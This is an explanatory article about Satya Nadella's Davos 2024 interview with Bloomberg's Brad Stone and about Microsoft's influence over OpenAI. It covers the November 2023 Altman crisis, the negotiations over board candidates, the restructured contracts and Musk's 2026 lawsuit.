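# Satya Nadella's Bloomberg interview at Davos, January 2024

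## The interview, its setting and who asked the questions

On 16 January 2024 Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, gave a public interview of about 25 minutes at Bloomberg House in Davos, Switzerland, during the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Brad Stone, Bloomberg's senior executive editor for global technology, asked the questions. The longest part concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company. Two months earlier OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, and four days later had agreed to take him back. Nadella told Stone that he was comfortable with OpenAI's structure, and that Microsoft wanted stability there but did not want control or a board seat.

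Bloomberg House was the news company's venue, a five-minute walk from the Forum's Congress Centre. In its programme for the week, Bloomberg (2024) scheduled Nadella for 8:30 a.m., after Kristalina Georgieva of the International Monetary Fund, with closing remarks at 8:55. Stone was due back at 4:45 that afternoon to interview Altman and Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs.

Emily Chang, another Bloomberg journalist, did not conduct the Davos interview and does not appear in the Davos programme. She interviewed Nadella about OpenAI on 20 November 2023, during the crisis. CryptoGlobe (2023) gives the date, and Bloomberg's audio page for the interview, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Talks OpenAI and Sam Altman's Future*, names Chang as host. The two had also spoken for Bloomberg's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), released that August, and they met again at a Microsoft developer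 conference for Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella on AI PC Plans, Taking on Apple, Fostering Competition* (2024), dated 20 May.

### How OpenAI worked in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Building large AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, and the nonprofit's directors concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for it. In 2019 they set up a commercial arm, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, that could take investors' money. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The first round's cap was 100 times, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

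The nonprofit's board governed the whole enterprise. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), explains that the nonprofit owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the commercial entities. The directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, not to investors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

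Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later investigated the partnership, and its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists payments of $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The three payments total $13 billion, so the undisclosed one was about $2 billion. In return, Microsoft received, among other things, an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and a capped share of its profits. Microsoft could vote only on the usual protections for a financial investor.

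Microsoft's absence from OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023 was partly its own choice. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given Microsoft the right to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right.

Sources disagree about what Microsoft owned. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz call it a minority owner of the commercial subsidiary, but Fortune (2023) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson that December as saying that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and only had a claim on profits. The question no longer applies, because on 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a corporation that issues ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts Microsoft's holding at the time of the change at roughly 27%.

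### The crisis of November 2023

At the start of that month the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

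On Thursday 16 November, Altman received a text asking him to join a video call the next day. On Friday, the board dismissed him and removed Brockman as its chair, and Brockman resigned from the company that evening. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). Nadella first responded by reassuring customers that a long-term agreement gave Microsoft "full access to everything we need" (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

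On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman was fired over a breakdown in communication with the board, not over malfeasance or the company's finances or safety practices. Khosla Ventures, an early investor, said it wanted Altman back. CNN (2023) reported that talks about his return followed but broke down. Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

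By Monday 20 November, the vast majority of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, many of them for Microsoft, unless the board resigned. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Some investors were looking into legal action against the board, according to Reuters reporting in RTÉ's *Timeline*.

Nadella spoke to Chang that Monday. He had just hired Altman, at least nominally, but left open the possibility that Altman might return to OpenAI. "Surprises are bad," he said in an exchange reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023). When Chang asked whether he would seek a board seat for himself or another Microsoft executive, he didn't say yes or no, but said that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" and would make sure some of them happened. No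 one had told him why Altman was fired. "I've not been told about anything," he said, apart from "some breakdown in communications", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023). He declined to say whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee at that moment.

The board's reasons stayed unclear for a long time. Jones mentioned a theory that the directors thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast at the expense of safety, which is hard to reconcile with Lightcap's memo. Later reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* is more specific. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

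Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that if the directors feared they could no longer supervise their chief executive, they carried out their duties responsibly by dismissing him. They also note that the employees who signed the letter had money at stake in a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the directors failed to persuade OpenAI's staff to support it.

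Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay. Nadella welcomed the change as a "first essential step" towards better governance. In messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the return, promised an independent review of the episode and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

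A board observer of this kind may attend meetings and see confidential information but cannot vote, including on the choice of directors, as Reuters explained in *Microsoft to take non-voting observer position on OpenAI board* (2023). An OpenAI spokesperson said in December that the role carried no "governing authority or control over OpenAI's operations". Microsoft chose Dee Templeton, a vice president with more than 25 years at the company, who had begun attending meetings by early January, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024). The arrangement addressed Nadella's complaint to Chang, since the board would find it harder to surprise Microsoft with a Microsoft representative at its meetings. Microsoft held the observer right only briefly, but had it when Nadella came to Davos.

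### The conversation in Davos

Stone opened with the stock market. Microsoft had passed Apple the week before to become the world's most valuable public company, and Nadella played this down as a "lagging indicator" that did not predict what would happen next.

The talk then turned to Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft was adding to products such as Word, Excel and Outlook and had made more widely available the day before. Nadella compared the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the release of Mosaic, the early web browser, in 1993. He said that people could now address computers in ordinary language and that computers had a new kind of "reasoning engine". Together, he said, these changes would cause familiar categories of software, such as the browser and the operating system, to merge.

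Stone and Nadella then discussed OpenAI for about five and a half minutes. Stone asked whether Microsoft was outsourcing a core capability, whether it relied too much on a partner with a different mission, and whether a capped-profit company under a nonprofit was a stable structure. Nadella defended the partnership as good for both sides. He tried to pass the question about structure to Altman, whom Stone was to interview later, but Stone pressed him for his own opinion. "I'm comfortable. I have no issues with any structure," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Nadella wants stability at OpenAI, not control*. When Stone joked that having a non-voting observer was like sitting at the back of the bus, Nadella said it did not matter to him.

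That is a milder position than the one he took with Chang eight weeks earlier, when he wanted changes and promised that some would come. By January, OpenAI had a new board and Microsoft had its observer. But Altman said at Bloomberg House that afternoon that the new board would examine the governance structure "from all angles", according to Reuters' *Microsoft CEO 'comfortable' with OpenAI non-profit despite Altman ouster*.

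Stone next asked whether AI in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had lived up to its promise. Nadella conceded that Google's position in search was very strong but expected AI agents to change how people look things up. On the year's elections, he said that disinformation was not new and that Microsoft was working on ways to verify where content came from. He said China was not a large market for Microsoft, which operated there mainly to serve multinational companies, and that he wanted to keep employing Chinese engineers within the limits of the US national interest.

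Stone then raised antitrust, because regulators in the European Union and the UK were looking at the OpenAI investment. Nadella called such scrutiny inevitable for a company of Microsoft's size and presented the partnership as a source of competition. An audience member asked what might succeed the smartphone, and Nadella praised a new AI gadget from the company Rabbit and said that new interfaces could make new hardware possible. The last question was about cricket, which Nadella loves and Microsoft sponsors in the United States.

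Nobody asked Nadella about international rules for AI. The closest question was Stone's about elections, which mentioned the "safe stewardship of AI", but Nadella spoke only about elections in his answer. His remark that a broad consensus on AI rules was emerging comes from a separate session that day with Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, which Letzing (2024) wrote up for the Forum. The Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) includes the recording, and Digital Watch's *A Conversation with Satya Nadella and Klaus Schwab* (2024) lists the time as 16:30 to 17:00, which overlaps with the slot scheduled for Stone's interview with Altman.

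### The state of the record

Bloomberg's audio page, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Talks Open AI Collaboration*, confirms that Stone conducted the interview in Davos. Bloomberg and Reuters each published a short news report. The only full text is *Bloomberg Talks: Microsoft CEO Nadella on AI Wave and Tech in 2024*, a transcript that Fireflies.ai made with its own transcription software. It supports the date of 16 January, since Stone mentions that Donald Trump won the Iowa caucuses "yesterday", and that vote took place on 15 January.

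The transcript is good enough to show the order of topics, but its exact wording is unreliable. It has "mixed trial" where Nadella evidently named a model from the French company Mistral, "GPD four" for GPT-4, and "PI" for Microsoft's small model Phi. Stone's joke about the bus breaks off before the end.

The news reports also have faults. Bloomberg presents Nadella's remarks that scrutiny was inevitable and that he wanted "new entrants" as one comment on the EU's inquiry. In the transcript, he makes the second remark more than a minute later, in reply to a different question, about whether the era of big acquisitions was over. Reuters quotes Nadella as calling Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI "not all conventional wisdom", but the transcript has "now all conventional wisdom". The transcript is probably right, because Nadella was contrasting how obvious the investment looked in 2024 with how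 risky it had been when Microsoft made it.

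## Nadella's case for a stable partnership without a board seat

Nadella argued that a good commercial deal protected Microsoft better than a vote on OpenAI's board would. He cited Microsoft's past partnerships, saying that Windows would not have existed without Intel's processors and that Intel would not have succeeded as it did without Windows. He had also worked with the German software company SAP on SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, and believed that both companies had gained. He called this approach "horizontal specialization", in which each company supplies one layer of a product and leaves the other layers to its partners.

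Nadella makes the rest of the argument at different points in *Bloomberg Talks*, the transcript of the interview. Microsoft builds the computing power, OpenAI uses it to train models, and Microsoft puts the models into its products. So when Stone asked whether Microsoft was outsourcing a core capability, Nadella replied that the real question was "who's outsourcing what to whom". He accepted that the two companies had different interests and stakeholders, so the deal had to benefit both. A partnership in which one side tries to take advantage of the other, he argued, does not last. Microsoft had known what OpenAI was when it invested. It now needed only a board that cared about OpenAI and kept the company stable, and a seat of its own was "not the critical path".

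OpenAI's legal structure makes this argument stronger than Nadella made it. Directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission, so a Microsoft executive on the board could not properly have put Microsoft's interests first. The profit cap did not bother Microsoft much either. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure, its cloud computing service, than from its capped return.

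But Nadella does not explain where stability comes from. In November 2023 the contract was in force and both companies were profiting from the partnership, but OpenAI's directors still dismissed Altman because their duty was to the mission. A deal that benefits both companies only restrains people who care about that benefit. Nadella's position that he has "no issues with any structure" is also hard to reconcile with his request for "good governance and real stability", since the structure determined who could dismiss the chief executive and whether they had to consult Microsoft first.

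### The argument from competition

When Stone raised antitrust, Nadella said that partnerships were one way to compete with "completely vertically integrated" companies, which make every layer themselves. He named none, but Google, with its own chips, models and search engine, is the obvious example. He said that without Microsoft's "highly risky bet" on OpenAI, "the incumbents would have been the winners".

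The court documents that GeekWire examined show that people inside Microsoft did think the bet was risky. In 2017 the company turned down OpenAI's request for 10,000 servers because of the cost, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI a year earlier and seeing no immediate breakthrough. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI. Concern about Google changed Nadella's mind, at least in part. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that he "got very, very worried" when he studied how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest. Competition with Google was therefore a real motive in 2019, not something Nadella thought up for regulators.

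It is harder to show that the incumbents would have won without Microsoft, which was an incumbent itself. Nadella testified in 2026 that no one else had been willing to fund OpenAI, but Amazon had supplied OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did, and in 2018 Altman was again looking for alternatives to Microsoft. Another large company might have made the investment later or on different terms.

Nadella also suggested that regulators talk to venture capitalists, because they know which markets are "no fly zones" where a start-up has no chance. Investors had backed Zoom, Slack and Notion in office software, so he considered that market open even though Microsoft was strong in it. In search, he could name no new companies. The test is a sensible rough guide to whether newcomers can enter a market, but it doesn't clearly favour Microsoft's position in AI. After the 2019 investment, Microsoft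 had supplied 85% of the money in OpenAI's commercial arm. If OpenAI could raise the sums it needed only from a giant company, venture money was not enough to open the market for the largest models.

Even if Nadella was right that the partnership helped competition, Microsoft could still have had influence over OpenAI. An investor can make a market more competitive by pushing a small company to sell products faster. ITPro's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft and OpenAI have a "pro-competition partnership"* reported that in January 2024 the European Commission was checking whether the investment was "reviewable under the EU Merger regulation". That depends on what power Microsoft had acquired. Merger law treats the effect on competition as a separate question, which matters only once a regulator has decided that it has a merger to review. Nadella called the partnership's benefit to competition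 a "no-brainer", but on the question of power he offered only his assurance that Microsoft did not have control.

### What changed between November and January

The simplest explanation for Nadella's milder tone in Davos is that he had already got the governance changes he called for in his interview with Chang. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had left the board, and Microsoft had its observer. Court documents later showed that Nadella had also been able to comment on candidates for the new board.

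Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO says he's comfortable with OpenAI's non-profit board* reports that Altman announced a review of OpenAI's governance structure the same day, to begin only once the company had filled the remaining board seats. So Nadella was comfortable with a structure that OpenAI might soon replace. Saying that he had no issues with "any" structure was useful because it left the decision to OpenAI without committing Microsoft to anything.

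Another possible explanation is that antitrust reviews had given Microsoft a reason to avoid a board seat. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had opened a preliminary inquiry in December, and American and European regulators had followed. According to ITPro, the British regulator was specifically concerned about Microsoft's observer seat, but the statement it quotes is vaguer, mentioning "a number of developments in the governance of OpenAI, some of which involved Microsoft". Still, a voting director would have given regulators better evidence of influence. Nadella also volunteered that "we definitely don't have control" when Stone asked only about OpenAI's structure.

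Nadella probably stopped asking for changes because OpenAI's new board satisfied him. Microsoft's lack of interest in a seat predated the regulatory reviews. It had never used its earlier right to appoint a director, and it settled for an observer in November, before the British inquiry opened. The reviews may well explain why Nadella was so emphatic about control, but that is an inference from the dates.

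### Could Microsoft control its own destiny?

Nadella told Stone he felt "very capable of controlling our own destiny". As evidence, he said Azure customers could choose among several models, including Meta's Llama and Microsoft's own small model, Phi. But he also called OpenAI's GPT-4 the best of the frontier models, the most capable kind, so Microsoft had substitutes for OpenAI's models only for simpler work.

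Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract let OpenAI's board alone declare that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft then risked losing access to later models, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. Nadella did not want a seat on the board and said one was "not the critical path". The board's power to end Microsoft's supply of new models is a serious problem for that claim, although a single Microsoft director could have been outvoted.

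Nadella answered Stone's question about outsourcing more frankly in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had been "outsourcing" much of the development of the core technology and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

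Musk's lawyer also produced an email that Nadella wrote in April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion. Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system. Microsoft later sold that software to IBM's competitors and outgrew IBM. Nadella was therefore worried in private about a partnership that had gone badly for the larger company, although the precedents he chose in Davos, Intel and SAP, had gone well for Microsoft.

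The testimony only partly undercuts the Davos claim. Nadella was explaining why he had insisted on rights to OpenAI's technology and on building up Microsoft's own knowledge. If OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, those rights would have let Microsoft keep running the models it already had, but they did not guarantee that it could make the next generation without OpenAI's researchers, many of whom it was then trying to hire.

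Microsoft has since reduced its dependence on OpenAI's models. In summer 2025 Charles Lamanna, then one of its presidents, proposed paying the AI company Anthropic for models to improve Copilot. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna recalled, as quoted by Parekh (2026). Copilot now draws on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Nadella discussed the change in June 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether Microsoft had been "lulled to sleep" by handing too much to OpenAI. Nadella disagreed and said the partnership was how Microsoft had come to compete in AI at all. But he wanted a line of models "which we control end-to-end" and did not want to give all of Microsoft's computing power to one company. Microsoft had just released seven of its own models under the name MAI. It had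 trained them from scratch, but Nadella said some of their performance came from a final stage that used OpenAI's technology.

A larger model, MAI-Base-2, finished its main training that autumn after 38 days on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman reportedly told staff that it beat the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing power. That comparison rests on private tests, and in mid-October Microsoft was still turning the model into a usable product.

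Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, as Prior (2026) reported from Microsoft's annual filing. That revenue was about 7% of the more than $331 billion total that Nadella announced on Microsoft's earnings call. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, or about 11% of the total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. A year's revenue from OpenAI was about twice the $11.9 billion that, according to CentrumXP, Microsoft had by then paid of its $13 billion commitment, so Hood's 2019 forecast was right about where the money would be. Microsoft does not disclose its margin on this business, so these figures don't show how much profit it makes.

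Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, but its AI business would lose most of its revenue. Corden (2026) reported an estimate that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. An analysis by techstock01 found that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than the companies that build frontier models. The same analysis found that Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts grew by 84% over the year, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI.

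### The new structure and the new terms

OpenAI did change its structure, with the support of Microsoft, which could have blocked the change. The 2019 agreement required major decisions to be approved by the investors who had contributed most of the money, and most of it came from Microsoft. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on deals, testified that this requirement covered OpenAI's conversion to an ordinary share-issuing company, according to GeekWire's account of the court documents. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the conversion, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement by the end of 2025.

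Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated over the size of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation presumably helped Microsoft, because its capped claim on profits would then be worth a larger share of the company. They agreed on a 32.5% stake, which new investment then reduced to about 27%.

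OpenAI (2025) announced the resulting terms on 28 October 2025, and Microsoft announced an amendment in April 2026. The table compares them with the earlier terms. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Share of profits, up to a cap | About 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
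| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, with later models at risk if OpenAI's board declared AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with access to 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure | API only on Azure, most other products on any cloud | Any cloud, normally Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | To 2030 | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
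| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not with OpenAI's research | Free to pursue it alone or with others | No change announced |

The October deal removed the cap on Microsoft's investment returns, as GeekWire reported during the trial. The April amendment's separate cap applies only to revenue-share payments. The Information put that cap at $38 billion, according to the same GeekWire report. In October, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

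Microsoft's conduct partly supports Nadella's remark about structure, since it accepted both a capped-profit company under a nonprofit and a more conventional one. But it accepted the second only after securing a large stake and protection against a declaration of AGI. Microsoft could block a new structure, so Nadella risked little by saying in advance that any structure would do.

Nadella was less successful in getting a stable partnership. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its access to OpenAI's technology, its revenue share and its exclusive right to host the API would continue to 2030. In February 2026 OpenAI made a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, which Windows Central linked to strong customer demand. In response, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI that its exclusive licence was unchanged. About two months later, the two companies made both the licence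 and the API hosting right non-exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone had achieved AGI.

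## The case that Microsoft influenced OpenAI without a vote

Critics of the partnership accept that Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board, but argue that it could influence OpenAI without one. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that power was useful only if OpenAI could still pursue its mission afterwards, which required money, computing power and researchers. Microsoft supplied most of the money and was the exclusive supplier of the computing power. In November 2023 it offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave.

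The job offer matters most to the argument. Employees who threaten to resign together normally risk their pay and their work, so a board can wait to see whether they mean it. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the models, so OpenAI's researchers could have continued their work there, and the nonprofit's directors would have had no authority over them. This gave a board that cared about safety a reason to take Altman back even if it still thought he should go, without anyone at Microsoft having to tell it what to do.

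### What the former directors said

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, gave a similar account when she testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes her as saying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

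Ilya Sutskever's testimony supports part of this case. Before the dismissal, he wrote a report for other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that did not favour safe AI development. He voted to dismiss Altman and then, days later, to reinstate him. According to Piedmont Exedra, he explained that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary". So at least one director changed his vote because he feared for the company, not because he had decided his report was wrong.

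In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and Tasha McCauley argued that a company's own governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments had to regulate AI firms. At OpenAI, that pressure came from Microsoft, but also from employees with money at stake.

Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were about to leave anyway. He did not want them to start a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters". Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company by 18 November, the day after the dismissal. If rival recruiters were as active as Nadella feared, many employees could have left without Microsoft's help. But they would have gone to different employers on different terms, and the board might have kept some of them. Microsoft's offer was open to everyone, so the employees could threaten to leave as a group.

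The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) read both companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors during the crisis. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition and played an important part themselves. The CMA's findings are close to Toner's account, and neither supports Musk's claim that Microsoft helped to engineer a "coup".

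### The messages about board candidates

On 21 November 2023, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court released the messages with the names blacked out, but most of the names became public when Nadella testified.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and investor, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors, GeekWire reported. His own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024.

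A director with close ties to Google could have had a conflict of interest at OpenAI too, since the two companies competed directly. The objection to Gordon is harder to defend, because Amazon's main rivalry was with Microsoft, in cloud computing. Musk's lawyer also asked why Nadella hadn't suggested anyone with a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". That was a reasonable concern for an investor, but the directors owed their duty to a mission in which safety was central.

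By evening, Altman was proposing the three-person board that OpenAI later announced, which included Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman wrote that he would accept the arrangement to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Nadella said in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored anything Microsoft suggested. Summers was chosen despite Smith's objection, which supports Nadella's account. The CMA also found that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive". Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors. "Vetted" is fair, but "approved" suggests a formal power that Microsoft did not have.

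Still, Altman is unlikely to have asked whether Microsoft could accept the new board if its answer did not matter. The messages also don't show whether Greene or Gordon would have been serious candidates if Microsoft had not objected. When Nadella played down the value of a board seat to Stone eight weeks later, Stone could not have known that Nadella had already discussed with others who should fill the seats.

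### What the contracts allowed

Microsoft also had formal rights that did not depend on a crisis. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft could take part in "major decisions" by OpenAI that affected how Microsoft commercialised the technology. It could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. Luciano-Adams describes the staff as engineers and dates the right to the 2023 agreement. Embedded engineers can learn a good deal about a company's plans, even though they cannot decide what it does.

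The CMA gives examples of how the relationship worked. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI went to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. It did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product with OpenAI's API instead. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about adding ChatGPT to its devices. That deal went ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. The CMA removed much of the detail from its published decision for commercial confidentiality, including most of what Microsoft did in these cases.

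Microsoft could also apply pressure through computing. OpenAI's computing needs grew quickly, and until January 2025 it could not use another supplier without Microsoft's permission. The regulator found that Microsoft's position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

In December 2023 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. OpenAI was trying to loosen its contracts with Microsoft by then, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. In 2023 it had reason to play that power down, because a finding of control could have led to a full merger investigation. The internal documents are therefore better evidence than either statement.

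OpenAI was also free to do things that Microsoft probably disliked. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and it later connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors.

Musk's lawyers relied on two remarks from inside Microsoft. The first was the phrase "we are effectively owning", from notes of a meeting between Microsoft executives in October 2020. The notes do not specify what they were owning, but the judge wrote that it was "presumably" OpenAI (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The second was Nadella's comment to the journalist Kara Swisher on a podcast that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". In court he said he was talking about the technology, and that customers needed confidence in it during the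 crisis. If OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI that the two companies were developing. "We have agency," he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

The explanation is believable, since Nadella spent much of that week reassuring customers. But it also supports the critics' case, because if Microsoft could keep the technology after a failure at OpenAI, it had less to lose from a confrontation than the directors did.

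Microsoft had a great deal of money at stake. In January 2023 Smith told its board that the $13 billion investment could return $92 billion. That figure is the sum of the caps on Microsoft's three investments, which were $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion according to the judge's order. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that the nonprofit would receive only about $6 billion of the first $275 billion paid out under the 2023 terms. When asked about the $92 billion, Nadella replied that the return could also have been zero.

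### What the verdict settled

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in August 2024. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had knowingly helped them. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent this one to a jury. She found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing "beyond vague suspicion", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The record included an email Scott wrote in March 2018, after Altman had shared plans for a commercial venture: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

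The jury did not rule on that evidence. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). SFist (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The Decoder (2026) examined the verdict form and found that the jurors had answered only the questions about the time limit. The court therefore did not decide whether anyone broke a charitable trust or whether Microsoft helped.

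Microsoft's best evidence was a 2020 post in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft only had to show that Musk had believed this for too long before suing, not that he was wrong. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling the jury to remember the post, as his colleague Jay Jurata recalled in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026).

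A decision on the merits would not have settled the question of control either. Jurata said the jury would have had to find that Microsoft knew of a breach and gave substantial help. Neither finding requires control, and a company can control another without breaking a trust.

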